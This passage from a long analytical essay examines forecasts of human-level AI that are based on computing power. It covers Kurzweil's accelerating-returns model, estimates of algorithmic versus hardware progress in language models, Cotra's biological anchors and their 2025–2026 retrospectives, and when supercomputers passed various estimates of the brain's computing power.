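d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV*

If spending is constant, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the amount that already exists, and computing speed rises exponentially. If spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth.

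The result depends on the first equation, in which doubling knowledge always doubles speed. Kurzweil thought this conservative, because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. But engineers may use up the easy improvements, so that each new piece of knowledge adds less. If speed rose only with the square root of knowledge and spending stayed constant, speed would grow linearly in the same model, with no fixed doubling time. Kurzweil therefore assumed the exponential growth he set out to explain, and only data can support that assumption.

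His fitted curve for calculations per second per $1,000 in year *y* is

10^(6 × 3.4^((*y* − 1900)/100) − 11)

The doubling time on this curve falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950, 1.2 years in 2000, 11 months in 2023 and less than eight months by 2050.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He considered this "conservatively high". Like Bostrom's 100, the figure of 200 is probably far too high as an average firing rate. At one calculation per second per connection, his method would give 10¹⁴. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he used 10¹⁶, which changes the date by only one doubling time.

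The 2001 essay gives these dates:

| Computing power | Date |
|---|---|
| A supercomputer equal to one brain | 2010 |
| One brain for $1,000 | About 2023 |
| One brain for one cent | About 2037 |
| All human brains (10 billion people) for $1,000 | About 2049 |
| All human brains for one cent | About 2059 |

Elsewhere in the essay he predicts that a personal computer will match one brain around 2020. All of these dates are for hardware. Kurzweil expected the software to come mainly from scanning and copying the brain.

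Kurzweil's 2023 date depends heavily on the doubling time continuing to shrink. His curve gives 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2000, which is 23 doublings short of his estimate for the human brain. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value of 1.2 years, those doublings would have taken until 2028. At the 1.7 years that Epoch AI measures for recent AI chips, they would take until 2039.

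From 2000 onward, Kurzweil's projections also use a different unit, the simple calculations in a neural network. He believed special hardware could perform these at least 100 times more cheaply than an ordinary processor, and he estimated that the change was worth about six years. The new unit may well be the right one for imitating a brain, but the saving occurs only once and does not require computers to become any faster.

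Kurzweil thought that an error of a factor of a thousand in his estimate of the brain's computing power would move the date by only nine years. This is true if computing power doubles every eleven months. With a doubling time of 1.7 years, the same error would move the date by 17 years.

### Can the trend continue?

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves criticised Kurzweil's forecast in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that science advances irregularly and does not seem to be accelerating exponentially. They also described a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding the brain reveals further complications. AI Impacts found the argument too qualitative to rule out any particular date. Most of the argument is about software and brain science, so Kurzweil could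 be right about hardware even if it is correct.

In *The End of Moore's Law* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks focused on the hardware trend, using Moore's law as an example of how the end of a long trend can also have a large influence on technology. By then, clock speeds had already stopped following their earlier trend, after rising for more than thirty years. A forecaster in 2000 who extended that curve to 2026 would have been wrong by a factor of several hundred.

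Kurzweil had anticipated this objection. In 2001 he predicted that Moore's law would end no later than 2019, when parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. He argued that each paradigm follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off. When one paradigm nears its limit, engineers move to another, and the S-curves join into a continuing exponential. This had already happened four times. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next, and mentioned nanotubes, optical computing and DNA computing among the technologies that might sustain growth. He thought the resources behind technological progress, mainly ingenuity and better tools, were practically unlimited for the coming century, unlike the food supply that limits the growth of a rabbit population in a new habitat.

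Events after 2004 partly support this reply. One source of speed ran out, engineers replaced it with parallel hardware, and throughput kept growing. But that hardware was still silicon, and most of Kurzweil's candidates are still not in general use. He also infers a law from only four successful changes, and gives no reason why a replacement must be ready when the old method fails or why it must improve as quickly.

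A trend can end for economic as well as physical reasons. Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac of IBM, who described Moore's law as "a set of industry expectations and goals". Chip makers used the law as a timetable and spent vast sums to keep to it, which helps to explain why growth was so regular. They will do so only while customers pay enough to cover the cost of the next generation of chips, as AI companies do at present.

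The evidence for acceleration is much weaker than the evidence for continued growth. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* reports that computing power has multiplied 20 quadrillion times in 80 years, an average of one doubling every year and a half. Kurzweil's curve predicts a doubling every ten or eleven months in 2026, but Epoch AI's figure for AI chips is 1.7 years, with 1.4 at the fast end of its range. The two measures are not identical, and operations per dollar have grown somewhat faster for buyers who can use numbers with fewer bits. Still, the recent rate is close to the long-run average and shows no sign of the steady acceleration that his law requires.

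In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil compared a mobile phone with the IBM 7094 he had shared as a student at MIT about forty years earlier. The phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, a billionfold gain in computing power per dollar, and he expected another billionfold gain in the next 25 years. A billionfold gain takes about thirty doublings, so his forecast requires one every ten months. At 1.7 years per doubling, the same gain would take about fifty years.

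## What computing capacity leaves out: programs and training

A computer as fast as the brain still needs a program, and hardware trends do not show when anyone will write one. Critics have raised this objection since the 1960s. The usual reply is that cheap computing power makes the program much easier to find. Researchers have tested this by measuring how much progress came from faster machines and how much from better methods. The older forecasts also left out the computing needed to train a system.

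### Dreyfus and Lanier on software

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that early successes in games and theorem-proving were not first steps towards general intelligence. People understand a sentence or a chess position partly through a sense of context and what matters, and Dreyfus doubted that anyone could write this down as rules. He compared the field's optimists to a man who climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon. If he was right, faster computers would not make these programs generally intelligent, because they were the wrong kind of program.

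Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, was more worried about how badly people write large programs. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he saw "no evidence that Moore's Law is steep enough to outrun" the problems of software without further intellectual achievements that nobody could foresee. He asked whether programs become unwieldy only because of human error or because of the nature of software itself. He thought this was the most important question about the future of mankind if the forecasts of Kurzweil and Moravec had any credibility.

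Lanier's objection is strongest if engineers have to write an intelligent program line by line. It is weaker for a system that learns, because the code that trains a neural network is fairly short and the complexity ends up in billions of numbers that the computer adjusts automatically. Dreyfus's argument also applies mainly to explicit rules, the approach McCarthy was still defending against Moravec in 1976. But somebody still has to invent a learning method, and neither point shows that it will work.

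### Can computing power find the program?

Moravec's reply was that faster machines let researchers test more ideas. The computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) later made a broader claim in *The Bitter Lesson*. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation are the most effective "by a large margin". He argued that researchers tend to plan as if computing power will stay constant, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computing power becomes available, and programs that rely on search or learning can use it to overtake those built on human knowledge. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

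Sutton and Dreyfus both thought that hand-written knowledge was a poor route to intelligence, but they disagreed on whether anything else a computer can do would work better. Sutton's history supports his view for the tasks he lists. However, it covers only tasks that researchers eventually solved, and it doesn't show how much computing a new task will need.

### Hardware and algorithms before language models

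If hardware is what matters, better algorithms should account for little of the progress in computing. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected records from fields where progress is easy to measure. Where she could, she subtracted the estimated contribution of faster computers from the overall improvement.

| Field | Rate of progress | Contribution of hardware |
|---|---|---|
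| Chess | About 50 rating points a year for four decades | About half, very uncertain |
| Go | About one stone a year for three decades | About half |
| Physics simulations | Varied | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year for two decades | Unclear; computing power rose 10,000-fold |
| Logical satisfiability problems | 5 to 15 percent a year | None; the contests fixed the hardware |
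| Mixed integer programming, a kind of optimisation | Speed roughly doubled each year | None; the tests used modern hardware throughout |

Overall, gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. Grace warned that this range may overstate the progress people care about, because researchers concentrate on what they can measure and writers pick out algorithms that improved quickly. For satisfiability problems, surveys that chose their problems afterwards found much faster progress than contests planned in advance. Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?* includes a probably extreme example of a calculation that became 43 million times faster, with processors contributing a factor of 1,000 and algorithms a factor of 43,000.

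A cleaner test is to run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. Fichte and colleagues did this in 2020 with satisfiability solvers. Solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. For these solvers, two decades of better programming therefore helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

It is odd that the two rates are similar, because chip makers and programmers do quite different work. Possibly they are similar because faster machines make it practical to use algorithms that need more computation, and let programmers try more of them. Some of the progress in algorithms would then be due to hardware, as Moravec's argument implies, but comparing growth rates can't establish this.

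Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the computing needed to match a well-known 2012 image-recognition system had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a later study of the same field, estimated a halving time of nine months, with a range of 4 to 25 months. It attributed about 45 percent of progress to computing power, 45 percent to algorithms and 10 percent to larger datasets.

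### Statistical estimates for language models

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a text, and its error at this is called the loss. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted this equation:

*L* = *A*/*N*ₑ^α + *B*/*D*ₑ^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N*ₑ is the effective number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and *D*ₑ is the effective amount of training text. The other letters are constants determined by the fit. Each effective quantity is the real quantity multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the date. If a 2020 model does as well as a larger 2016 model, the factor accounts for the difference in size. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × words of text, so the growth of the two factors gives the rate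 at which better methods reduce the computing needed.

Ho and colleagues found that the training compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Between 2014 and 2023, better methods had the same effect as increasing compute about 22,000 times, while actual training compute grew about a millionfold. They attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to computing power and larger datasets, and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms.

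The figure of 22,000 is an extrapolation. No pair of models in the data shows a saving even half that large. Ho and colleagues warned that nobody had shown modern methods would let a tiny model match a huge one.

Later studies measured progress by test scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Anson Ho also worked on, combined many tests into one scale and estimated that the training compute needed for a given score falls sixfold each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the price of using models at a given level of performance and found a threefold fall per year after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. This figure is for running models rather than training them, so its agreement with Ho's first figure is partly a coincidence.

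Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Their regression separates the effects of training compute, release date and developer. Methods shared across the industry reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 in a little under two years, roughly threefold a year. At the frontier, however, 80 to 90 percent of performance came from computing power. Better methods mattered much more for small models. Among major developers, the minimum training compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold.

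Their frontier result probably exaggerates the role of computing. The best model in their first period is Meta's Llama 2 70B, and they find that the top model's compute then grew by nearly 5,000 times. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 in the same period. Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters and trained on about 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 25 times as much, so growth measured from GPT-4 would be about 25 times smaller.

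### Experiments on individual improvements

A statistical fit cannot show which inventions reduced the computing needed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for them by training small networks with and without particular improvements. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the separate savings come to a factor of 21.7, but a network with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older design because some of the gains overlapped.

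They then varied the size of the networks. The older design, the LSTM, reads text one item at a time, while the newer transformer compares all the items in a passage with one another. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a weak level of performance to 29-fold at a stronger one. If this trend is extended to the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP typical of notable models in 2023, the switch to early transformers reduces the computation needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between network size and amount of text, known as Chinchilla scaling, reduces it by another factor of 3.7, and all other improvements by 2.6. The combined reduction is about 3,400-fold, compared with Ho's 22,000.

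On this account, two changes produced 88 percent of the gain (on a logarithmic scale), and both needed large amounts of computing to be effective. The weak point is the extrapolation, which goes about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained. A small error in the measured slope would greatly change the factor of 352.

Better training text is another possible source of progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued from experience that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better data. Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by training combinations of model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and newer designs by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced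 it by a factor of only about 15 over the six years, much less than the 44 expected from multiplying the two.

Patel and Han cautioned against concluding that work on model design was unimportant, since many design changes keep very large training runs from breaking down, and small experiments can't show that benefit. Small models may also gain more from careful filtering of training data, because they have less room for useless material.

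| Estimate | What it measures | Saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given loss | 3 times | 1.5 to 64, with updated data |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a given level across tests | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running a model, without hardware gains | 3 times | – |
| Mertens and colleagues | Training compute for a given MMLU-Pro score | About 3 times | – |
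| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions, at the scale of notable models | 2.1 times | – |
| Patel and Han | Designs and text, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.6 times | 1.5 to 1.65 |

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho reviewed the existing estimates and raised his own to about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50 times. His figure includes improvements in post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful system. Most studies leave these improvements out. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and said his guess might change from day to day.

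### Why the two contributions are hard to separate

Computing power and methods improved in the same years, and the newest models usually have more of both, so a regression has few cases in which one changed while the other stayed fixed. Ho's 2024 equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out that the estimate is biased if developers with better methods tend to use more or less computing than others. By Ho's later account, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

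Distillation trains a small model on the output of a large one, which lets the small model learn with much less computing. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the ability of the model it copied and used about 3 percent of the computing. Researchers normally count only the small model's training, so the saving seems to come from a better method even though the large model had to be trained first.

The deeper difficulty is that the benefit of better algorithms may depend on the amount of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the usual assumption as *C* = *A* × *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* the quality of algorithms and *T* training compute. Anything that *T* doesn't explain counts as *A*. The paper contrasts this with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while *A* is smaller than *T*. In that case, if compute stops growing, capability can't rise above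 *T*², however good the algorithms become. Both versions could fit a period in which compute grew every year, but they predict very different things once compute stops growing.

Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who invent nothing new and train the same modern design with more compute each year. Their efficiency rises 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

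The growth of computing and the growth of algorithms may therefore not be separate trends that a forecaster can multiply together. If the savings come mostly from scaling up a few inventions, a slowdown in spending on computers would slow both. That would support Sutton, since the good methods would depend on computing power for their advantage. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scales because they expected more computing. With a fixed budget, they might have found different ones.

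### Running a mind and training one

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil's comparisons are about running a mind that already exists. The computing needed to make one is a total, spread over the length of the training.

Training a model can take far more computation than running it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters and needs about two FLOP per parameter for each token, so writing ten tokens a second takes 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Training it on 300 billion tokens took about six FLOP per parameter for each token, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in total. A computer just fast enough to run GPT-3 at ten tokens a second would have needed nearly 2,900 years to train it.

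A brain running at Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would do about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first thirty years, or about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Thirty-year total (FLOP) | GPT-4, in lifetimes | Grok 4, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
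| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

Even at the top of Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, at least one developer has already used more computing to train a single model than a brain uses in growing up. By his central figure, GPT-4 used twenty times as much as a growing brain, yet it still could not do many things that an ordinary adult can. Either the brain does more computing than Carlsmith thinks, or the training methods of 2023 used computing much less efficiently than a child does.

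With a better method, 10²⁴ FLOP might still be enough for human-level AI. Grok 4 doesn't have the experience of 500 people, because its training was nothing like a human upbringing and much of the brain's computing goes to sight and movement. The lifetime total also leaves out evolution, which gave newborns a brain structure that makes learning easier. AI developers have to find a suitable structure by experiment, and the figure for the final run doesn't include the computing for those experiments.

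A 10¹⁵ FLOP/s machine would need thirty years to perform the computation of a thirty-year upbringing, so a forecast of when such hardware will arrive leaves out the time needed for training. To finish in four months, developers would need 90 of these machines or a single machine 90 times as fast, which would arrive 13 years later if computing power doubled every two years. After training, the same hardware could run 90 copies of the trained program.

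### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, rebuilt the old forecast around training. She wanted to know when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, which she defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computing that would take, so she used six guesses based on biology, which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarises. The weights are her probabilities that each guess is right.

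| Anchor | What determines the training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing a brain does from birth to age 32 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network that runs at about the brain's rate, with feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after months or years | 15% |
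| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computing done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all six anchors are too low. The evolution anchor is by far the largest, at about 10⁴¹ FLOP in Cotra's report. The "horizon" is how long a developer has to run the system to find out whether a small change made it better or worse. If that takes a year instead of a second, each piece of feedback requires about 30 million times as much computing.

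Each anchor gives a range of possible requirements, and the weighted ranges combine into one probability distribution for the computing needed with the methods of 2020. Cotra then asked, for each later year, how large a training run someone would pay for:

affordable compute = spending on the largest run × FLOP per dollar

Better algorithms reduce the compute required over time. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of the distribution of required compute that lies below the amount affordable that year. Cotra's median estimate was just after 2050.

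She assumed that better algorithms halve the computing requirement every two to three years. Her main source was the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown had found for image recognition. She chose a slower rate because researchers can work directly on improving a narrow, well-defined test, but not on improving a system that doesn't exist yet. She said she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

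### Yudkowsky's criticism and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He saw it as a more elaborate version of Moravec's. He argued that brains and AI programs use computing so differently that a forecaster can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. In his view, the amount an AI program needs depends on which methods people discover, and he expected a change of method too large to describe as a steady reduction in the computing required. He also thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then.

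Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, replied that the report was meant to set bounds on the date. He argued that large anchors such as evolution help with this even if nobody would train a system that way, because it would be surprising if AI needed more computing than evolution did. This is a fair defence of the report as an argument that transformative AI will probably come this century, but it does little to answer Yudkowsky's main complaint, which was that the estimated date was too late.

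Others accepted the framework but questioned parts of it. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the result came mostly from assuming that Moore's law would continue, and that the forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper about image recognition. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* proposed merging several anchors into one model with two levels: training a single network and searching for a good design. Evolution corresponds to the search and a lifetime to the training, so treating them as competing estimates separates two things that AI developers have to do together.

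### The retrospectives of 2025 and 2026

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which let AI speed up AI research, moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions behind these forecasts with Epoch AI's measurements. Scott Alexander used Crox's results in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) to work out why the report's date looked too late.

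Cotra's figures implied that effective compute, the product of actual training compute and algorithmic progress, would grow 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's figures give 10.7-fold growth, with actual compute growing 3.6-fold and algorithms contributing another threefold. Cotra was nearly right about spending and prices but expected algorithms to improve only 1.3-fold a year. That assumption accounts for about three quarters of the gap between the two growth rates, measured on a logarithmic scale.

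According to Alexander, Cotra's model had about twelve orders of magnitude to cross. At 3.6-fold growth a year, this takes 22 years, or until 2042. Cotra's median was later because her model has spending grow more slowly in later years. Correcting only the rate for algorithms shortens the 22 years to 13, and correcting everything shortens them to just under 12. Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got 2030.

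Alexander concludes that Cotra's method was sound but one input was wrong. He notes that no new method of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared by 2026, although Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. He also thinks the choice of anchor mattered little. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and the average is close to the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. He says this may have been luck.

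The evidence for this verdict is weaker than it looks. Alexander judges the corrected date of 2030 by how well it matches what people in the field now expect, but those expectations may rest on the same trends. He rules out the shortest horizon because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, but Cotra's horizon is the delay before feedback during training, which can differ from the length of the tasks a system can do. The threefold rate for algorithms is also questionable, because such estimates can depend on scale.

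Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had noticed a related fault before the retrospectives. Cotra used a single value for algorithmic progress instead of a range, which made her forecast too confident. It gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many people now expect. Ho's range for algorithmic progress, 2-fold to 50-fold a year, shows how much the date depends on the value chosen. If actual compute grows 3.6-fold a year, crossing twelve orders of magnitude from 2020 takes until 2034 at the bottom of his range, about 2028 at his best guess of tenfold, and 2025 at the top.

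## What happened when the hardware arrived

Supercomputers passed the estimates of the brain's computing power used in the dated forecasts one after another between 1996 and 2018, and no human-level machine appeared on any of those dates. Single processors passed most of the same estimates 12 to 14 years later.

### When computers passed each estimate

This table lists the first supercomputer to pass each figure on the HPL benchmark, which uses 64-bit numbers. Most of the dates come from R&D World's *A Look Back at Top #1 Systems on the TOP500 List* (2015).

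| FLOP/s | First supercomputer | Who proposed the figure for the brain | What AI could do at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | ASCI Red, 1996 | Moravec, 1970s | Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 |
| 10¹³ | Earth Simulator, 2002 | Moravec, 1988 | Go programs still lost to good amateurs |
| 10¹⁴ | BlueGene/L, 2005 | Moravec, 1998; Bostrom's low figure | A driverless car finished a 212-kilometre desert race |
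| 10¹⁵ | Roadrunner, 2008 | Carlsmith, 2020 | A Go program beat a professional who gave it a nine-stone start |
| 10¹⁶ | K computer, 2011 | Merkle's high figure; Kurzweil, 2005 | IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! |
| 10¹⁷ | Summit, 2018 | Bostrom's high figure; top of Carlsmith's range | Programs had beaten the best Go players and were setting records on reading tests |

ASCI Red first exceeded 10¹² FLOP/s in December 1996 (*World's first teraflop supercomputer decommissioned*, 2006), and TOP500 lists its speed as 1.068 × 10¹² (*No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*). BlueGene/L ran at 1.368 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2005 (TOP500, *June 2005*), and the K computer ran at 1.051 × 10¹⁶ in 2011 (TOP500, *Highlights*). Summit reached 1.22 × 10¹⁷ in June 2018.

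By late 2005 Moravec's figure for the brain, 10¹⁴ operations per second, was appearing in the trade press as fact. BlueGene/L had doubled its speed to 2.8 × 10¹⁴, and eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* reported that it was nearly three times as fast as the average human brain, a claim that depends on Moravec's figure.

The next table gives peak speeds for single processors, from their makers' specifications. Speeds further down the table are for calculations on numbers with fewer bits, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

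| FLOP/s | Processor | Year | Precision | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | AMD Radeon HD 4850 | 2008 | 32-bit | $200 |
| 10¹³ | Nvidia Titan X | 2016 | 32-bit | $1,200 |
| 10¹⁴ | Nvidia Titan V | 2017 | 16-bit | $3,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 8-bit | About $30,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | AMD MI355X | 2025 | 4-bit | Tens of thousands of dollars |
| 10¹⁷ | None at a similar price by late 2026 | – | – | – |

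A chip's speed depends heavily on the precision of the numbers it uses. Lux, a new American supercomputer, has just over 4,000 MI355X chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026), it can do 3.17 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers and 4 × 10¹⁹ with 4-bit ones. Each chip therefore does about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 64 bits, slightly less than Moravec's 1998 estimate for the brain, and about 10¹⁶ at 4 bits, a hundred times his estimate. At 8 bits, which Carlsmith thought precise enough for synapses, the figure is about 5 × 10¹⁵.

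Groups of AI chips have passed far higher estimates. The largest known AI data centres have the combined computing power of 15.8 million H100s, according to an Epoch AI count reported in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so together they could do about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP/s. The two largest, Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, account for 2.1 million of these H100s and could do about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s between them. Carlsmith was more than 90 percent confident that half that, 10²¹ FLOP/s, would be enough for one brain. The data centre figures are peak speeds, which a brain simulation would be unlikely to reach.

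### The hardware forecasts

| Forecast | Expected hardware | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 10⁹ bits of storage by about 2000 | ASCI Red had about 10¹³ bits of memory in 1997 | Met |
| Moravec, 1976 | 10¹² operations/s for $1 million by about 1986 | No computer did 10¹² at any price until 1996 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1978 | 10¹² for $10 million by about 1998 | $8.5 million to $12 million in 2000–2001 | Two or three years late |
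| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 | $1,200 graphics card in 2016 | Early |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ in a supercomputer by about 2008 | 2005 | Met |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ for $1,000 in the 2020s | About 2020, with 16-bit numbers | Met on that count |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ in a supercomputer in 2004–2008 | 2005 | Met |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁷ in a supercomputer in 2015–2024 | 2018 | Met |
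| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ in a supercomputer by 2010 | 2013 | Three years late |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 by about 2023 | Under 10¹⁵ for $1,000 in 2025, with 4-bit numbers | Missed |

Good is missing from this table because his guess of 1978 came with no dated forecast of computing power. In 1962, he estimated that the machine would cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

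Moravec's 1978 forecast did better than his 1976 one because it dropped the expected burst of faster progress. In October 1998, Bostrom reported that the US Department of Energy had ordered a supercomputer that would do 10¹³ operations per second for $85 million, or $8.5 million for each 10¹² operations per second. The machine, evidently ASCI White, reached 7.2 × 10¹² on HPL in 2001, which makes the price closer to $12 million for each 10¹².

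Both of Bostrom's ranges were right. The speed of the fastest supercomputer rose from 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second in December 1997 to Summit's 1.22 × 10¹⁷, doubling about every 15 months, midway between the 12 and 18 months he had assumed. He also reported IBM's plan to build a machine above 10¹⁵ in about 2005, but no supercomputer reached that speed until 2008.

The forecast of $1,000 hardware is harder to judge. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a $700 graphics card from 2020, passes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. A complete computer built around it cost more than $1,000, though perhaps not in 1998 dollars. But Moravec was counting the instructions of a general-purpose computer, and a graphics card gets near its peak only when it multiplies large blocks of numbers. Grace (2015) notes that in 2009 he put home computers at about 10,000 MIPS and thought they needed another 20 or 30 years to match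 the brain. She knew of no evidence for the slowdown he described and found recent prices in line with his earlier forecast. His 2009 figure also leaves out graphics cards. The $200 Radeon from 2008 did 10¹² FLOP/s, the equivalent of a million MIPS.

Kurzweil overestimated how much computing power $1,000 would buy in 2023. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a $2,000 card from 2025, does about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers, so even two years later $1,000 bought only about a twenty-fourth of what he forecast. If computing power per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy the full amount in about 2033.

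### Were the machines too weak, or just unavailable?

In October 2005, Bostrom noted that supercomputers had exceeded Moravec's estimate and that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence. This would not have surprised McCarthy, who thought computing capacity had never been the obstacle. Moravec's explanation was that AI researchers could not use the machines.

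Moravec was right about who owned the supercomputers. ASCI Red belonged to a weapons laboratory, and according to LLNL, BlueGene/L helped maintain the American nuclear stockpile without test explosions. Moravec wrote in 2004 that several supercomputers could do more than 10¹³ operations per second but that none was available for robotics. Virginia Tech had built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, while the company Seegrid was building self-navigating vehicles with about 10⁹ operations per second on board. In 1998 Moravec had estimated that a typical AI program had 500 MIPS available, when ASCI Red was about two thousand times as fast.

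Some evidence also supports McCarthy's view, including a result in the same 1998 paper. A program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years, and Moravec reports that it ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. That is about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ instructions, or roughly one second's work for BlueGene/L, so an ordinary machine was enough once it had the right program. But McCarthy's view was always most plausible for tasks like theorem-proving.

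Neural networks are a better test, because researchers had been using their basic method, backpropagation, since the 1980s, well before the networks succeeded. The method calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. In 1998, Bostrom thought it worked well for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, and he expected neuroscience to supply a better method by about 2012.

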